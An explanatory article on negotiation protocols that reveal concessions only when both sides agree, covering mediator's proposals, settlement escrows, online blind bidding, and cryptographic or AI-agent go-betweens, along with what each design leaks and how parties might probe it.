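# Negotiation protocols that reveal concessions only when both sides concede

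## Why neither side wants to concede first

Two negotiators can both want the same compromise and still fail to reach it, because neither will be the first to propose it. Agreement-only protocols are meant to avoid this problem. Each side secretly gives its position to a go-between, which announces a result only if the two positions are compatible. The go-between may be a mediator, a company, a cryptographic computation, a piece of secure hardware or an AI model. Each side makes a conditional concession, which takes effect and becomes known only if the other side also concedes.

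### A dispute over 100

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, and each has publicly demanded 75. The demands add up to 150, so no division can satisfy both. Each week without a deal costs both of them money, through lawyers' fees or lost wages, for example. Privately, each would be glad to accept 50 today.

Offering 50 first would weaken A's position because it would show B that A will accept less than 75, which B couldn't be sure of before. A would learn nothing about B in return. B could then treat 50 as the starting point for more bargaining, reject it, repeat the demand for 75 and wait. A still couldn't rule out that B will never move, so A would have to decide how long to bear the losses from delay before taking the 25 that B's demand leaves.

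Conceding first is dangerous because of the gap between the terms a party hopes for and its reservation value, the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. A hopes for 50 but would take 25 over no deal, so A's reservation value is 25 or lower. If A's reservation value were 50 and B knew it, B would gain nothing by holding out. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $500 for a product but would pay up to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learned it would know how far the price could rise before the buyer left.

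Erdogan and colleagues also measured the effect of revealing such figures. They had ten AI models bargain over a single good, each against a copy of itself. In one condition the two agents knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed; in another they knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. For Grok 4.7, with six messages per negotiation, the exact figures raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 80% to 100%, but made the deals much more lopsided. Their score fell from 0.89 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 gives one side everything; 0.17 is roughly the score of a 96–4 split. Yet seven of the ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did better overall with the exact figures at that length. So exposure does not always lead to exploitation, at least between AI agents. These tests also revealed both sides' figures to both agents, whereas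 if A offered 50, only A would be giving something away.

### Bluffing and waiting

How B should answer an offer of 50 depends on whether B thinks A is flexible or inflexible. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) distinguishes flexible parties, which would compromise if they had to, from inflexible ones, which never settle for less than their demand. Even if inflexible parties are rare, the possibility that they exist lets a flexible party pretend to be inflexible. A and B are both flexible, and both demand 75 because that is what an inflexible party would do.

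In 1960, Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a struggle to establish commitments to favourable positions. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) starts from this idea and identifies a model published by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in 2000 as its standard mathematical version.

The bluffing leads to a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose from delay until one gives in. It can drag on because each side loses little by waiting and could gain a lot. Suppose a week's delay takes 2% off the value of whatever a party ends up with. If A intends to accept 25 anyway, waiting a week loses A half a point. If B gives in during that week, A gets 75 instead of 25, a gain of about 50 points. Waiting another week is therefore worthwhile for A as long as A sees slightly more than a 1% chance that B will give in, and B faces the same calculation.

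Suppose A breaks the pattern and offers 50. Fanning and Wolitzky explain why, in the theory, this is nearly equivalent to surrendering. A would delay accepting B's terms only if it expected B to soften soon. Each day that B doesn't soften makes A surer that B is inflexible, until A is sure enough to give in. B can foresee this, so it only needs to hold on until then. When the two can make offers frequently, the wait shrinks to almost nothing. A hoped to get 50 by proposing the fair division, but it gets 25.

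That result comes from a model whose players reason without mistakes, and many real negotiators propose a compromise without ending up on their opponent's terms. Still, Miller and Gertner's *Settlement Escrows* (1994) cites reports from attorneys that they often resist proposing a settlement first because they fear signalling that their case is weak.

A reputational deadlock is a standoff that lasts because each side fears that conceding will mark it as weak. Fanning works through a dispute with these demands, between two equally placed parties who care only about the average amount they receive. A flexible party can expect 25 from the standoff, the same as if it had conceded on the first day, because delay cancels out anything it might gain if the other side concedes first. If two flexible parties could recognise each other, they would settle at once for 50 each.

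In a lawsuit, a concession can also make a settlement worth less to the other side, and this is Miller and Gertner's main concern. A's offer of 50 told B about A's resolve but did not change what the 100 was worth to B. A plaintiff who offers to settle for a small sum may also reveal facts about the case, for instance that the injury was slight and the claim would do badly at trial. The defendant then has less reason to pay to settle, so the offer lowers the defendant's own reservation value. Miller and Gertner contrast this with a pay negotiation in which the worker's alternative wage becomes known. The worker has lost a secret, but the work is worth as much to the employer as before. Miller and Gertner expect delay to be worse in the lawsuit.

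### Who is watching

Others besides B can often profit from A's weakness. An insurer that settles a doubtful claim has to think about the next claimant, and a union leader who accepts half of a demand will have to face the members, and the same employer in the next round of talks. A therefore has to consider how a show of weakness will look to later opponents or onlookers as well as to B.

The present opponent can exploit a concession only while the dispute is open. Once A and B have signed at 50, B can't use A's willingness to bend in this dispute, because there is nothing left to hold out for. The later audience is mainly a danger after a deal is signed. A failed offer that nobody hears about does A no harm with them, but the signed deal may, since anyone who remembers A's demand for 75 and hears of the settlement can see that A came down.

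A procedure that hides failed concessions thus addresses a party's worry about its present opponent. Miller and Gertner acknowledge this limit in their proposal. One reason for impasse that they leave out of their analysis is a defendant's wish to keep a reputation for toughness to deter future litigation, and they think their device is less likely to have an effect in such cases.

### Dunlop's remedy

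John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, described the problem and a way around it in 1984, in a passage that Fanning quotes. In the difficult last stage of a negotiation, which Dunlop called the "end-play", each side would rather the other moved, and any move may give the impression that the side making it would go all the way to the other's position.

The remedy is for the mediator, rather than either side, to propose a compromise. In the dispute over 100, the mediator draws up a package, here an even split, and asks A privately whether A would accept it if B did. A says yes. The mediator then asks B the same question without revealing A's answer. If B also says yes, the mediator brings the two together and announces that, "even if they do not know it, they have an agreement." If B says no, the mediator drops the package, and A goes back to demanding 75. On Dunlop's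 account, A's acceptance does not prejudice A's position, because it was conditional and only the mediator heard it.

This appears to need very little to work. Unlike an arbitrator, the mediator can't impose terms, and need not know anything about the dispute that the parties don't already know. The mediator only has to make a proposal that neither side must claim as its own, and stay silent if it fails.

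Some good evidence supports mediation as a whole. Fanning cites a 1991 study by Emery and colleagues that randomly assigned contested child custody cases to mediation or a control group. In the mediated group, 89% of cases settled out of court, compared with 28% in the control group. But mediators also acknowledge grievances, calm the atmosphere and establish facts that both sides can accept, so the difference in settlement rates doesn't show how much of the effect, if any, came from Dunlop's technique of carrying conditional acceptances back and forth.

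### Later versions

Dunlop's mediator supplies the terms, and the parties answer yes or no. In the published version of *Settlement Escrows*, Gertner and Miller (1995) let the parties to a lawsuit supply the terms themselves. Each party submits a money offer to an agent, who keeps the offers secret unless they cross. Online blind bidding turned much the same idea into a business in the late 1990s, using software to compare sealed money offers and settle the dispute if they cross. Cybersettle's *Company Profile* (2000) describes a service for insurance claims, designed by two lawyers, that reveals only the settlement amount.

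All of these require the parties to trust someone to keep the secret. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, can remove this need by letting the parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, use it as a preliminary check between a buyer's AI agent and a seller's. The agents compute whether the most the buyer would pay is at least the least the seller would take, and they learn only yes or no. They stop if the answer is no; otherwise, they still have to negotiate the price.

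Another approach is to run the AI agents inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs known code and hides its data even from the machine's owner. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models an inventor who must show an idea to an investor to get paid for it, but risks the investor taking it without paying. The inventor's position is similar to A's, although the secret is an invention rather than a price, because the other side can exploit whoever reveals something first. In the model, tamper-proof programs control both disclosure and payment, so the inventor can reveal the idea without that risk, at least up to a certain value.

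AI agents already bargain on people's behalf without such protocols. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a one-week market in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention. The agents made their offers openly in chat channels. In one exchange over a folding bicycle, the seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they agreed on $65. They easily avoided a deadlock, though the sums were small and the people behind the agents were colleagues. For more capable systems with more at stake, a forum post, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers a neutral arbitrator that several AI systems would build together, so that each could be fairly confident no other had secretly biased it.

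A party that enters 50 with any of these go-betweens will want to know whether the protocol guarantees that a failed offer stays secret from both the go-between and the opponent, and that both sides receive the result if there is one. Better cryptography or hardware may strengthen these guarantees.

Even perfect secrecy might not end the deadlock, because A and B must still prefer saying yes to the mediator over continuing to bluff. Fanning calls Dunlop's account intuitively appealing but thinks it "far from obvious" that such techniques explain why mediation works. *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning, 2021), the published version of the analysis, finds that announcing a deal only when both sides have privately accepted it can leave flexible parties better off, but only if the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both have accepted.

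## What each side learns when only agreement is announced

An agreement-only protocol has to meet three conditions:

1. Each side gives its position to the go-between, and the opponent doesn't see it.
2. The go-between announces a result only if the two positions are compatible. Otherwise it stays silent or reports a bare "no deal", which amounts to the same thing.
3. If the go-between announces a deal, both sides carry it out.

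The first condition can cover whether a party has answered at all. In Miller and Gertner's proposed settlement escrow, the agent doesn't reveal even whether an offer exists. InstantSettle, a British website for settling legal disputes, reveals more. When one party submits a bid, the site emails the other to invite one. The email leaves out the amount, but the recipient learns that the opponent is ready to name a figure. Secrecy can also fail by accident. The mediator Marc Alexander (2023) advises colleagues in *Mediator settlement proposals* to email each side's lawyer separately, because one careless "reply all" would show the opponent an acceptance.

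In a secret deal, by contrast, the parties know the terms and hide them from everyone else. In 1962 the United States privately promised the Soviet Union that it would remove its missiles from Turkey, and left the promise out of the public settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet leaders heard the offer before accepting anything, so they would have known about it even if the talks had collapsed. An agreement-only protocol hides failed offers from the opponent, but the parties are free to publish a successful one.

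An agreement-only protocol hides each side's concession from the other unless both concede. Vague wording serves a different purpose. A ceasefire text might call for withdrawal "from disputed areas" without listing them, so that each government can tell its public that it gave up little. The go-between in an agreement-only protocol needs positions definite enough to compare. Ordinary confidentiality, such as California's rules on mediation, limits what people can repeat or use in court afterwards, but an opponent who heard the offer still knows it.

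### Yes or no to a single proposal

In the simplest version, which Dunlop described, each side answers yes or no to the go-between's proposal. Martin Quinn, a mediator, specifies in an article on the website of the dispute-resolution company JAMS (2014) that unless both sides say yes, the mediator says only that there is no settlement. Logicians call this function AND. If the go-between proposes an even split in the dispute over 100, there are four possible cases.

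| A's answer | B's answer | Announcement | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deal at 50 | B said yes | A said yes |
| Yes | No | No deal | B said no | Nothing |
| No | Yes | No deal | Nothing | A said no |
| No | No | No deal | Nothing | Nothing |

A party that says no learns nothing about the other's answer, because its own no has already settled the result. If B says no, it hears "no deal" whether A said yes or no. This protects A in a way that openly offering 50 did not, because B can't refuse the compromise and also find out that A would have taken it.

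A party that says yes learns the other's answer. *McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023), a study of what secure computations reveal through their results, analyzes the same function with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A party that enters 1 can read the other's input from the output, however good the cryptography is. Alexander points out that in mediation, if no deal is announced, the accepting party necessarily knows that its opponent refused, and will probably have to reconsider whether the case can settle. IAM's *Getting past impasse with mediator settlement recommendations* nevertheless describes the procedure as one in which "no one gets hurt", because the side that refused never hears of the other's yes.

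### What silence implies

A now knows that B refused, but not why. An inflexible B would always refuse 50, but a flexible B might also refuse, hoping to get 75 later. The more often flexible parties refuse, the less the silence should worry A.

Suppose that before answering, A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is inflexible. Out of 100 such opponents, 40 are inflexible and 60 are flexible. If every flexible opponent says yes, only the 40 inflexible ones produce silence, so A can be certain after a silence that B is inflexible. If flexible opponents say yes only half the time, 30 of them also produce silence. Then 40 of the 70 silent opponents are inflexible, and A's estimate rises from 40% to about 57%.

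Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. If a flexible opponent says yes with probability q, then after A has said yes and heard silence:

Probability that B is inflexible = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − q))

This equals 1 when q is 1 and 0.57 when q is 0.5. If A had said no, silence would have been certain whatever B was like, so the estimate would have stayed at 0.4. Noise has the same effect as reluctant opponents. If every flexible opponent said yes but the go-between stayed silent after half of the double acceptances, A's estimate would again be 0.57, because A couldn't tell a refusal from a suppressed agreement.

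If A says yes and B refuses, the protocol hides A's yes from B, so A does not look weak. But A can tell that B refused, and may see B as strong. Miller and Gertner recognise that this inference helps the side that refused, which gives a flexible party some reason to refuse. They claim only that the escrow reduces the damage done by making a reasonable offer.

Their account of lawsuits shows where the reduction comes from. In open bargaining, a plaintiff who makes a low demand, aimed at defendants who know they will probably lose, also reveals the weakness of the claim to a defendant with a strong defence. In the escrow, that defendant enters a figure too low to settle with anyone and hears nothing, so it can't tell whether the plaintiff made a low demand, a high one or none. Only defendants willing to meet the low demand learn of it, and by then the case has settled.

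### When the parties name the price

In settlement escrows and blind bidding, the payer enters the most it will pay and the claimant the least it will take. If the payer's figure is at least as high as the claimant's, the go-between needs a rule for setting the price, and that rule determines how much each side learns from the deal.

A common rule is to split the difference. In InstantSettle's example, the payer bids £12,000 and the claimant £10,000, and the site announces the midpoint, £11,000. Each party can work out the other's bid by doubling the price and subtracting its own bid. The payer subtracts £12,000 from £22,000 and learns that the claimant would have taken £10,000, while the claimant subtracts £10,000 and learns that the payer would have paid £12,000.

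If the deal is binding, neither side can use this knowledge in the present dispute, but it could still matter to an insurer and a law firm that will negotiate again next month. If the payer could back out, it would have a strong reason to refuse £11,000 and offer £10,000.

Other rules reveal less. *Privacy and Data Balkanization* (2020) describes a cryptographic sale in which the price is the buyer's bid, so the seller learns the bid, but the buyer learns only that the seller's minimum was no higher. If a go-between sets the price before either side answers, as Dunlop's mediator does, neither side learns the other's exact limit. With the same two limits, the rules compare as follows.

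| Rule | Price | What the payer learns about the claimant's minimum | What the claimant learns about the payer's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two bids | £11,000 | It is exactly £10,000 | It is exactly £12,000 |
| The payer's bid | £12,000 | It is £12,000 or less | It is exactly £12,000 |
| Fixed in advance at £11,000 | £11,000 | It is £11,000 or less | It is £11,000 or more |

A fixed price can prevent a deal that both sides would accept. Had the go-between picked £12,500, the payer would have refused, and the two would have left without a deal even though anything from £10,000 to £12,000 suited them both. Under the midpoint rule, the parties reach a deal whenever their bids cross. The table also relies on the parties entering their true limits, and under the second rule in particular, a payer has an obvious reason to bid less than it would really pay.

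Failed bids also reveal information. In InstantSettle's second example, the payer again bids £12,000, but the claimant bids £14,000, and the site reports only that the bids did not overlap. The payer can infer that the claimant's bid was above £12,000, and the claimant can infer that the payer's was below £14,000. How much a party learns depends on how serious its own bid was. A payer who bids £100 learns nothing new, because it already knew the claimant wanted more than that.

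Some systems settle a case before the bids cross. The patent for Cybersettle's system, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, gives an example in which a case settles at the midpoint if the offer is at least 70% of the demand. An insurer that offers $70,000 can therefore end up paying $85,000 if the claimant demands $100,000. The wider margin produces more deals, and the insurer also learns more when an offer fails. If the $70,000 offer fails, the insurer knows that the claimant demanded more than $100,000, whereas under a strict crossing rule it would know only that the demand was above $70,000.

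### Trying again

One failed attempt narrows the range of the other side's possible limits a little, and repeated attempts can narrow it to a single value. The danger is greatest when the parties can ask whether a deal is possible without committing to one, as in Roy and Singh's preliminary check, which returns only "feasible" or "infeasible".

Suppose a seller's minimum is 10,000, and the buyer knows only that it lies somewhere between 0 and 16,000. The buyer's agent enters a false maximum of 8,000 and gets "infeasible". It then tries 12,000 ("feasible"), 10,000 ("feasible") and 9,000 ("infeasible"). These four checks narrow the minimum to a figure above 9,000 and no higher than 10,000. Each answer halves the range, so 14 checks are enough to find the exact figure. Roy and Singh report that a check takes 120 milliseconds on a fast device, so an agent free to repeat it could finish in under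 two seconds.

Zinkus and colleagues built software that finds such sequences of questions automatically. Given only a description of a secure comparison between two numbers, it approximately rediscovered this halving strategy, which uncovers a 32-bit number (about four billion possible values) in 32 runs. Each run is still cryptographically secure, because the protocol guarantees only that a run reveals nothing beyond its answer. Limiting the number of attempts helps if the go-between can enforce the limit, but Zinkus and colleagues warn that one party may unknowingly deal with several others who are working together. Five apparent buyers, for example, could pool their answers.

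A binding protocol makes the search harder because the first compatible pair of bids ends the negotiation. A payer that discovers 12,000 is enough can't go back and test 10,000, but it can start low and raise its bid gradually. If the claimant leaves a bid of 10,000 in place and the payer may bid as often as it likes, the payer can enter 8,000, then 8,500, and so on until the bids meet. It then pays 10,000, whereas one round of honest bids would have cost it 11,000.

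Miller and Gertner favour a single round unless the parties learn something new between rounds. If litigants know they will get a second chance, each can submit an aggressive figure in the first round, in case it works, and save the reasonable one for later. Both sides then do this, and the first round achieves little. Miller and Gertner would consider a second escrow after the parties have exchanged evidence, though they accept that expecting a second escrow weakens the first.

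The Cybersettle patent allows three rounds, and the software permanently deletes the bids from any round that fails. Deletion protects the figures from later snooping, but the parties can remember their own bids and reason from them. An insurer whose offers of $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 all fail under the 70% rule knows that the claimant's last demand was above about $114,000.

Jarque, Ponsatí and Sakovics, in *Mediation*, analyse a version without separate rounds. Each party keeps a secret offer with the mediator and can improve it at any time but never withdraw it. The mediator announces an agreement as soon as the two offers are compatible. Jarque and colleagues argue that if parties could withdraw offers, nobody would leave a compromise in place for long. Each party would submit one briefly to check whether the opponent was offering one too, then withdraw it. Two willing parties could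 then miss each other repeatedly because they had checked at different moments.

Go-betweens are sometimes tempted to help by telling the parties that they are close. *Automated dispute settlement method* (Kixmiller, 2005), a patent application, describes software that does this. One party sets a margin, and if the offer is below the demand but within that margin, the software shows both figures to both parties. With a margin of 1,500, for example, it would reveal an offer of 9,000 and a demand of 10,000. The disclosed figures are binding, so either party can accept the other's within a set period. But each would rather the other accept, so they face a small standoff over the last 1,000, now knowing each other's positions.

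A vaguer message reveals less, but still a good deal. If the payer hears only that the gap is no more than 1,500, it knows that the demand is above 9,000 and at most 10,500. If it hears nothing, it knows that the demand is above 10,500, whereas without closeness messages it would know only that the demand is above 9,000. A party can also learn from an offer it never expected to succeed, which undoes the protection against unserious bids.

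Open haggling after a secret check can reveal what the check concealed. Roy and Singh's agents bargain for up to ten rounds once they know a deal is possible. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes an AI agent buying health insurance on a secret budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking increases suggest a limit of about $3,000. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations and trained three kinds of prediction model on the offers. The models estimated the budget to within 5% of the possible range in 82–83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle.

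Adding random variation to the offers cut the models' success rate to 33–40%, though the models had trained only on offers without it. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement also fell, from 97% to 90%. The simulated agents' offers were unusually easy to interpret because each agent followed a fixed curve that reached its budget in the last round. A protocol in which the go-between sets the price produces no such series of offers.

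### Saying yes as a test

The truth table shows that only a party that says yes learns the other's answer. If a yes isn't binding, B can always say yes and learn A's answer without giving anything up. If the go-between announces a deal, B knows that A will accept 50, and can then claim to have changed its mind and demand 75 again. If the go-between stays silent, B knows that A refused. A learns from the announcement that B said yes, but B can claim that was only a test.

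Colbeck (2007), in *The Impossibility Of Secure Two-Party Classical Computation*, a paper on the limits of quantum cryptography, discusses this as the dating problem. Two people, A and B, each secretly enter whether they would like a date, and the computation returns 1 only if both enter yes. The computation can't make them turn up, though someone who doesn't would lose the other's trust. Colbeck argues that if the only purpose were to learn the other's input, someone whose answer was truly private would refuse to take part, because the other could learn it for certain by entering yes. A therefore has good reason to enter a true answer only if B's yes has consequences for B.

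A contract is the usual way to provide them. Under Cybersettle's patent, the claimant's lawyer agrees in advance to accept any settlement the system produces. Miller and Gertner suggest including in the plaintiff's offer a request to dismiss the lawsuit, which takes effect if the offers cross and the defendant pays. Alexander explains that under California law a written acceptance of a mediator's proposal isn't necessarily binding, because the rules that keep mediation confidential may also keep the acceptance out of court. The parties can avoid this by signing an agreement that says it is binding and may be shown to a court.

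Software agents that negotiate with strangers may need a faster remedy than a lawsuit. Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2016), in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, study agents that pretend to negotiate to collect information about their opponents. They propose that a trusted third party first check that the buyer's maximum is at least the seller's minimum, and that the number of rounds be limited. If the agents still fail to agree, the sale goes ahead anyway, with the buyer paying its declared maximum, the seller receiving its declared minimum, and the community keeping the difference. With limits of 12,000 and 10,000, the failure costs the pair 2,000. A buyer that declared 15,000 just to pass the check could end up paying 15,000. The rule doesn't discourage a buyer from declaring too little, a problem that Buron and colleagues leave open.

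### How large a deposit

A milder remedy is a deposit that a party forfeits if it says yes and then backs out. The deposit must be larger than what the party expects to gain by backing out. Suppose the go-between has announced a deal at 50. B now knows that A will bend, and thinks it could get 65 by backing out and holding firm. B expects to gain 15 this way, so it will keep its word if the deposit is more than 15.

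B may never have meant to accept 50, however. Its alternative to a false yes is then an honest no, from which it would learn nothing. Let p be the chance that A says yes, g the value to B of learning that A said yes, and h the value to B of learning that A refused. B loses the deposit D only if A said yes, because a false yes that meets a refusal produces silence and nobody can detect it. The test brings B an expected gain of pg + (1 − p)h and an expected loss of pD, so it doesn't pay as long as

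D ≥ g + h × (1 − p) / p

If learning of a refusal is worthless to B, this reduces to D ≥ g, so the deposit must at least match the value to B of knowing that A would concede. Otherwise it has to be larger. If knowing that A said yes is worth 20 to B, knowing that A refused is worth 3, and A says yes 60% of the time, the deposit must be at least 22. If A instead says yes only 10% of the time, the deposit must be at least 47, because B would usually learn A's answer without paying for it.

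The go-between will rarely know these values, so it would have to err on the high side. An honest party loses little because it gets the money back, but a party without 47 to spare can't take part.

It makes sense for the forfeited money to go to A, because B has exposed A's willingness to concede. Designers of cryptocurrency swaps reason in a similar way. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) considers trades in which Alice locks up her coins and Bob can still walk away, leaving her unable to use them for a long time. Bob's freedom to leave is valuable to him, like a financial option, so he should pay Alice a fee for it. Both put down a deposit, since otherwise Alice could walk away as soon as Bob had put down his. Bentov and Kumaresan's *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* uses the Bitcoin network to collect a fixed penalty from anyone who quits a joint computation after receiving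 its result.

### Concessions that software can't carry out

If the payer gives the money to the go-between before the bidding starts, the claimant does not have to trust the payer to pay after the announcement. The go-between can release the agreed sum to the claimant and return the rest, so neither side can back out after learning the other's answer. The same works for anything the parties can prepare in advance and leave with the go-between, such as a signed contract or the text of a joint statement.

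A troop withdrawal can't be deposited with a third party. Suppose two governments secretly tell a mediator that each will pull its forces back 20 kilometres if the other does, and the mediator announces that they have an agreement. The withdrawal takes weeks, and whichever army moves first is vulnerable until the other follows. Either government can delay, leave some units behind or send troops back later, and the two may disagree about whether this has happened. A deposit of money helps only if both accept somebody's judgment of who broke the agreement, and the ground may have more military value than any sum a government would hand over. The governments could divide the withdrawal into short stages, with inspectors confirming each one before the next begins, so that neither gets far ahead of the other.

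## Human and commercial go-betweens: mediators, settlement escrows and blind bidding

### The mediator's proposal

Mediators call Dunlop's technique a mediator's proposal and usually save it for when ordinary bargaining has stopped. Suppose a plaintiff has come down to $300,000, the defendant has gone up to $120,000, and neither will move again. The mediator writes one complete package in which the defendant pays $200,000 within 30 days, the plaintiff drops the lawsuit, and both keep the terms confidential. Both sides receive the same text and deadline, and each answers yes or no to the mediator alone. Neither may accept with changes, because passing on a counter-offer would show the other side how far the side that made it was willing to go. The mediator announces a settlement only if both say yes in time. Otherwise the last positions each side has seen are still $300,000 and $120,000.

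A written package can include things that a sealed sum of money can't, such as an apology, a job reference or payment in instalments. The hard part is choosing the package, because the mediator wants a figure that both sides will accept, which may differ from what a court would award, and has to judge it mostly from the parties' private remarks. Because the parties know this, a plaintiff who expects a proposal near the middle has a reason to stay at $300,000 for longer and to tell the mediator in confidence that anything under $250,000 is hopeless.

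Miller and Gertner suggested that a mediator who shuttles between the parties, passing on only some of what each says, might make them more willing to reveal what they would accept. They added that a full argument would have to explain why the parties tell the mediator the truth and what the mediator stands to gain, and they knew of nobody who had made one. Fanning later took up the first question in an analysis of mediation.

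### A clerk with two envelopes

Miller and Gertner's own proposal is an escrow that requires no judgment from the go-between, and they suggest that a court clerk could run it. Each side of a lawsuit may leave a cash figure with the clerk. If the figures match or cross, the court imposes a settlement at the midpoint. If not, the parties go on bargaining as usual.

Their model shows why a party might put an offer into the escrow that it would never make openly. In the model, everyone knows the defendant will lose at trial, but only the plaintiff knows how large the award will be. The plaintiff can make a demand. If the defendant refuses it, both sides pay the costs of the next stage, and the defendant makes a final offer. If the plaintiff refuses that offer, both sides pay the further costs of a trial.

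In an invented example that fits the model's conditions, the award could be anything from $20,000 to $120,000, with every amount equally likely. The first stage costs each side $5,000 and the trial another $10,000. A plaintiff who expects an award of $30,000 or less has a weak case and would like to settle now for $35,000.

An open demand for $35,000 would fail, because the defendant would realise that only a plaintiff with a weak case asks for so little. Such a plaintiff would keep at most $20,000 after paying for a trial, so the defendant would refuse, pay $5,000 to reach the next stage and offer $20,000, which the plaintiff would have to accept. The defendant would then spend $25,000 instead of $35,000. Plaintiffs can foresee this, so they don't make the demand.

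A defendant that enters no offer in the escrow can't tell which plaintiffs are weak, so it can't save its $20,000 offer for them. Entering $35,000 then costs the defendant slightly less than holding back. A weak plaintiff does as well by taking $35,000 at once as by spending $5,000 to wait for a better final offer.

| | Without the escrow | With the escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Settles in the escrow | Not available | 10% of cases, for $35,000 |
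| Settles on the final offer | 20% of cases, for $30,000 | 20% of cases, for $40,000 |
| Goes to trial | 80% of cases | 70% of cases |
| Average legal costs for each side | $13,000 | $11,500 |

The final offer rises to $40,000 because a defendant whose escrow offer has failed concludes that the plaintiff's case isn't weak. Plaintiffs gain $2,500 on average, and the defendant saves $500.

These gains are possible in the model but not certain. If each side expects the other to leave the escrow empty, neither has a reason to enter anything, so an escrow that nobody uses is also a stable outcome. The model also assumes that the trial costs more than the first stage. When it doesn't, some cases settle early even without the escrow, and the escrow usually adds less. If the range of awards the parties are uncertain about is narrower than about $52,000, with the costs above, every case settles at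 once without an escrow.

Miller and Gertner think the escrow would help with several problems that the model leaves out. A plaintiff who gets a decent open offer from a defendant learns that the case is worth the expense of a private investigator or a better expert witness, and one who might have dropped the case will now keep it going. People also tend to discount a concession because their opponent made it, but in the escrow they hear of a concession only once it has produced a settlement. Each lawyer can still make aggressive demands in the open, which matters because Herbert Kritzer's study of ordinary lawsuits found that aggressive opening positions tended to go with better results.

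Even if escrows work well, litigants may not agree to use them on their own. Miller and Gertner argue that weak cases benefit most from an escrow, so a party that suggests one makes its opponent suspicious. Both sides may want an escrow but neither will suggest it, just as neither wants to be the first to concede. The two would therefore have courts provide an escrow in every case. Parties who didn't want to settle could enter an absurd figure or nothing. Easier settlement might attract some lawsuits filed only to extract a payment, though Miller and Gertner doubt that the effect would be large.

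This answer is less convincing for commercial contracts, where the parties could agree on an escrow before any dispute exists. Miller and Gertner offer three explanations for why they don't, including that lawyers draft the contracts and earn more from slow disputes, but admit that none is completely convincing.

### Testing the escrow in the laboratory

Babcock and Landeo (2004) ran a laboratory experiment of the kind Miller and Gertner had called for. Participants bargained in a version of the pre-trial model, some with an escrow added to the ordinary bargaining and some without. When one side had private information, settlement was significantly more common with the escrow. Settlements also improved as a percentage of true damages.

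Ring (2012), in *A New System for Managing and Resolving Monetary Claims*, reports that participants in the experiment who had the escrow settled 69% of the time, against 49% for those without it. Those with the escrow also settled at an early stage more than twice as often, and their litigation costs were 37% lower.

This is good evidence that adding an escrow to open bargaining helps, since both groups could bargain openly and only one had the escrow. It is weaker evidence about standoffs over reputation, because the model behind the experiment concerns hidden facts about a claim, and laboratory participants have no union members or future claimants to face.

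Ring, a Boston lawyer, is also a principal of Fair Outcomes, which offers its own escrow. One party can start it alone, which is meant to avoid the problem of who suggests using an escrow. That party enters a binding figure, which stays open for a fixed period such as 30 days. The other party learns that a figure exists but not how much it is, and can secretly enter and revise its own. If the first figure is at least as good for the second party as the one it entered, the claim settles at the first figure. The second party's entry therefore never affects the price, so it gains nothing by entering less than it would pay. The first party is still tempted to ask for more than it would accept.

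If the claim doesn't settle, the company will give either party an affidavit confirming the figure that party entered. Ring's theory is that people want to be able to show later that they didn't walk away from a reasonable settlement. If a coin toss will decide whether a defendant owes $10,000 or nothing, a party that entered $5,000 can defend its choice however the coin lands, while an opponent who held out for more and lost can't. The affidavit gives up some secrecy by design, because a party can choose to show it to the opponent during the dispute and reveal the concession that the escrow had hidden.

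### Cybersettle's three rounds

Cybersettle built a business on sealed offers without waiting for the courts. Its customers were mainly insurers, who usually bid first. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an insurer's claims handler entered three offers in advance, one for each round. The claimant's lawyer then received notice of the case and entered three demands. The software compared each round's offer with that round's demand, in order. If the offer exceeded the demand, the case settled at the midpoint. As explained above, each side can work out the other's bid from the midpoint.

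For example, an insurer might enter $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and a claimant $110,000, $90,000 and $70,000. The first two rounds fail. In the third, the offer is $10,000 above the demand, and the case settles for $75,000.

This arrangement partly solves Miller and Gertner's problem of who suggests the escrow. Under Cybersettle's patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, the software can automatically send the claimant's lawyer a letter once the insurer has entered a case. If an insurer enters all its routine claims, the lawyer can't tell from the letter how worried the insurer is about any one of them. The patent also promotes the system to claimants as a way to make demands without the risk of appearing irresolute, because the insurer never sees a demand that fails.

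Parties could get past the limit of three rounds by submitting a case again. Pinsent Masons reports a product liability claim that settled through Cybersettle for $12.5 million, possibly the largest settlement on any such website at the time. All three rounds of the first submission failed. The parties submitted the case twice more the next day, and it settled on the third submission, less than 24 hours after the first. They may have made up to nine pairs of bids.

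Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, tested an option similar to Cybersettle's option of settling near misses over 40 rounds of laboratory bargaining. In some groups, cases settled only if the defendant's offer reached the plaintiff's demand, while in others they settled if the offer plus 30% reached it. The margin made bids more aggressive and did not produce more agreements, though the effect was weaker when a breakdown was a more credible threat.

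In their theory, a defendant willing to pay up to 100 offers the full 100 when there is no margin, because under their rule bids that cross settle at the plaintiff's demand. With a 30% margin, the defendant offers about 79. Adding 30% to 79 gives about 103, so the lower offer offsets nearly all of the margin's effect.

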